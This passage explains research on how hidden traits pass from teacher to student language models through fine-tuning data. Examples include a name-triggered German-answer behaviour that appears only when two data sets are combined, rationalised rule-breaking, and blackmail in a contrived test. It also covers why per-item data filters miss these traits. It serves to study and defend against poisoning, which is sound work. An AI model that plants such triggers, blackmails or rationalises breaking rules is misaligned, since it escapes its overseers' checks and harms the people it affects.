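Together, the lists raise the second parameter by 0.25, so the student comes to like owls more. List 2 alone would have lowered that parameter. The dot product of each change with the teacher's own change, (1, 2), is 0.1 times the gap squared, which is never negative. Every list therefore moves the student towards the teacher overall, even if it slightly weakens the student's liking for owls. The calculation works only because the student starts from the same parameters as the teacher did. With thousands of lists, each one may contribute so little that removing it has no measurable effect.

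Sometimes two sets of data together produce a trait that neither can produce alone. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a teacher model to always answer in German, then had it write 5,000 number lists for requests that mentioned the name Michael. A student model trained on these lists never answered ordinary questions in German. But when the researchers added 100,000 lists that the same teacher model had written for other users without the German instruction, the student answered in German 72 per cent of the time if the question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training longer on the original lists had no such effect, and training on twenty times as many lists of the original kind led to German answers at most 4 per cent of the time.

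They explain this with a simple regression model. Suppose the tendency to answer in German is the sum of one weight for being asked for a number list and another for the name Michael. The German teacher's lists always involve both, so they require only that

weight of task + weight of name = 1

Training favours putting the weight on the task, which has no effect when someone asks an ordinary question. The other lists include the task without the name and are unrelated to German, so they push the task's weight to 0. The name must then have a weight of 1.

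Removing either set of lists lowers the rate of German answers from 72 per cent to zero, so the two separate effects add up to 144 points, twice the total effect. With two copies of a photograph, removing either copy has no effect, but removing both changes the output. Removing one item at a time therefore overstates the effects of items that work only together and misses the effects of items that can replace each other. Clarke and colleagues point out that checking training data one part at a time has the same weakness, since the German teacher's lists seem harmless when tested alone.

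Influence scores can still reveal useful signals in data that nobody could interpret. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, fine-tuned models on lists of truly random numbers, with no teacher model. They estimated how much each number pushed the model towards naming, say, the elephant as its favourite animal. They then retrained the original model with selected numbers left out of the loss, and found that this could change the animal it named. The numbers that worked best differed between models, and even between training runs with different random seeds, so a number such as 64 has no fixed connection to elephants.

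### Trying to remove an inherited trait

Engineers often fine-tune new models on answers written by older ones, so traits can spread unintentionally. *Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits* (2026) reproduces such transfers with openly available models, including one that often expresses negative emotions. In Koghuashvili (2026), *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, the teacher model favours gambles and sometimes makes up reasons for choosing them. Student models learned to rationalise breaking a rule, and this could happen even when they had trained only on dilemmas in which either choice was allowed, where a filter for violations would have found nothing to remove.

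*Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, Google DeepMind, 2026) identified small sets of prompts that affected two unwanted traits, confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test. Having a different model answer these prompts removed the traits, but deleting the prompts did not. The remaining answers may carry the same traits, which would make the deleted ones unnecessary. The new answers may also teach the trained model to behave differently, as when Luo and colleagues rewrote influential examples. So the experiment shows that engineers can remove the traits by replacing the answers to these prompts, but not that the traits came from those prompts.

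*GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 26 November 2026) reports an attempt to detect a transferred trait and trace it to the data. The researchers used a set of answers from a teacher with a hidden trait and a matching set from a clean teacher. Their method, GradDiff, identified the trait without the researchers specifying what to look for.

Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, gives figures, though they are less reliable than figures from the researchers themselves. The traits were fondness for Reagan, Stalin, Catholicism or the UK. Another new method selected 1 per cent of the teacher's answers and replaced them with their clean counterparts. This cut the rate at which students mentioned the subject from 63 to 31 per cent, while replacing random answers cut it only to 61. If these figures are right, a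 few answers had much more effect than the rest, although none openly mentioned the subject. But engineers rarely have a clean counterpart for every training example. According to the summary, the researchers call their test unrealistically favourable, and their first attempts in more realistic settings failed.
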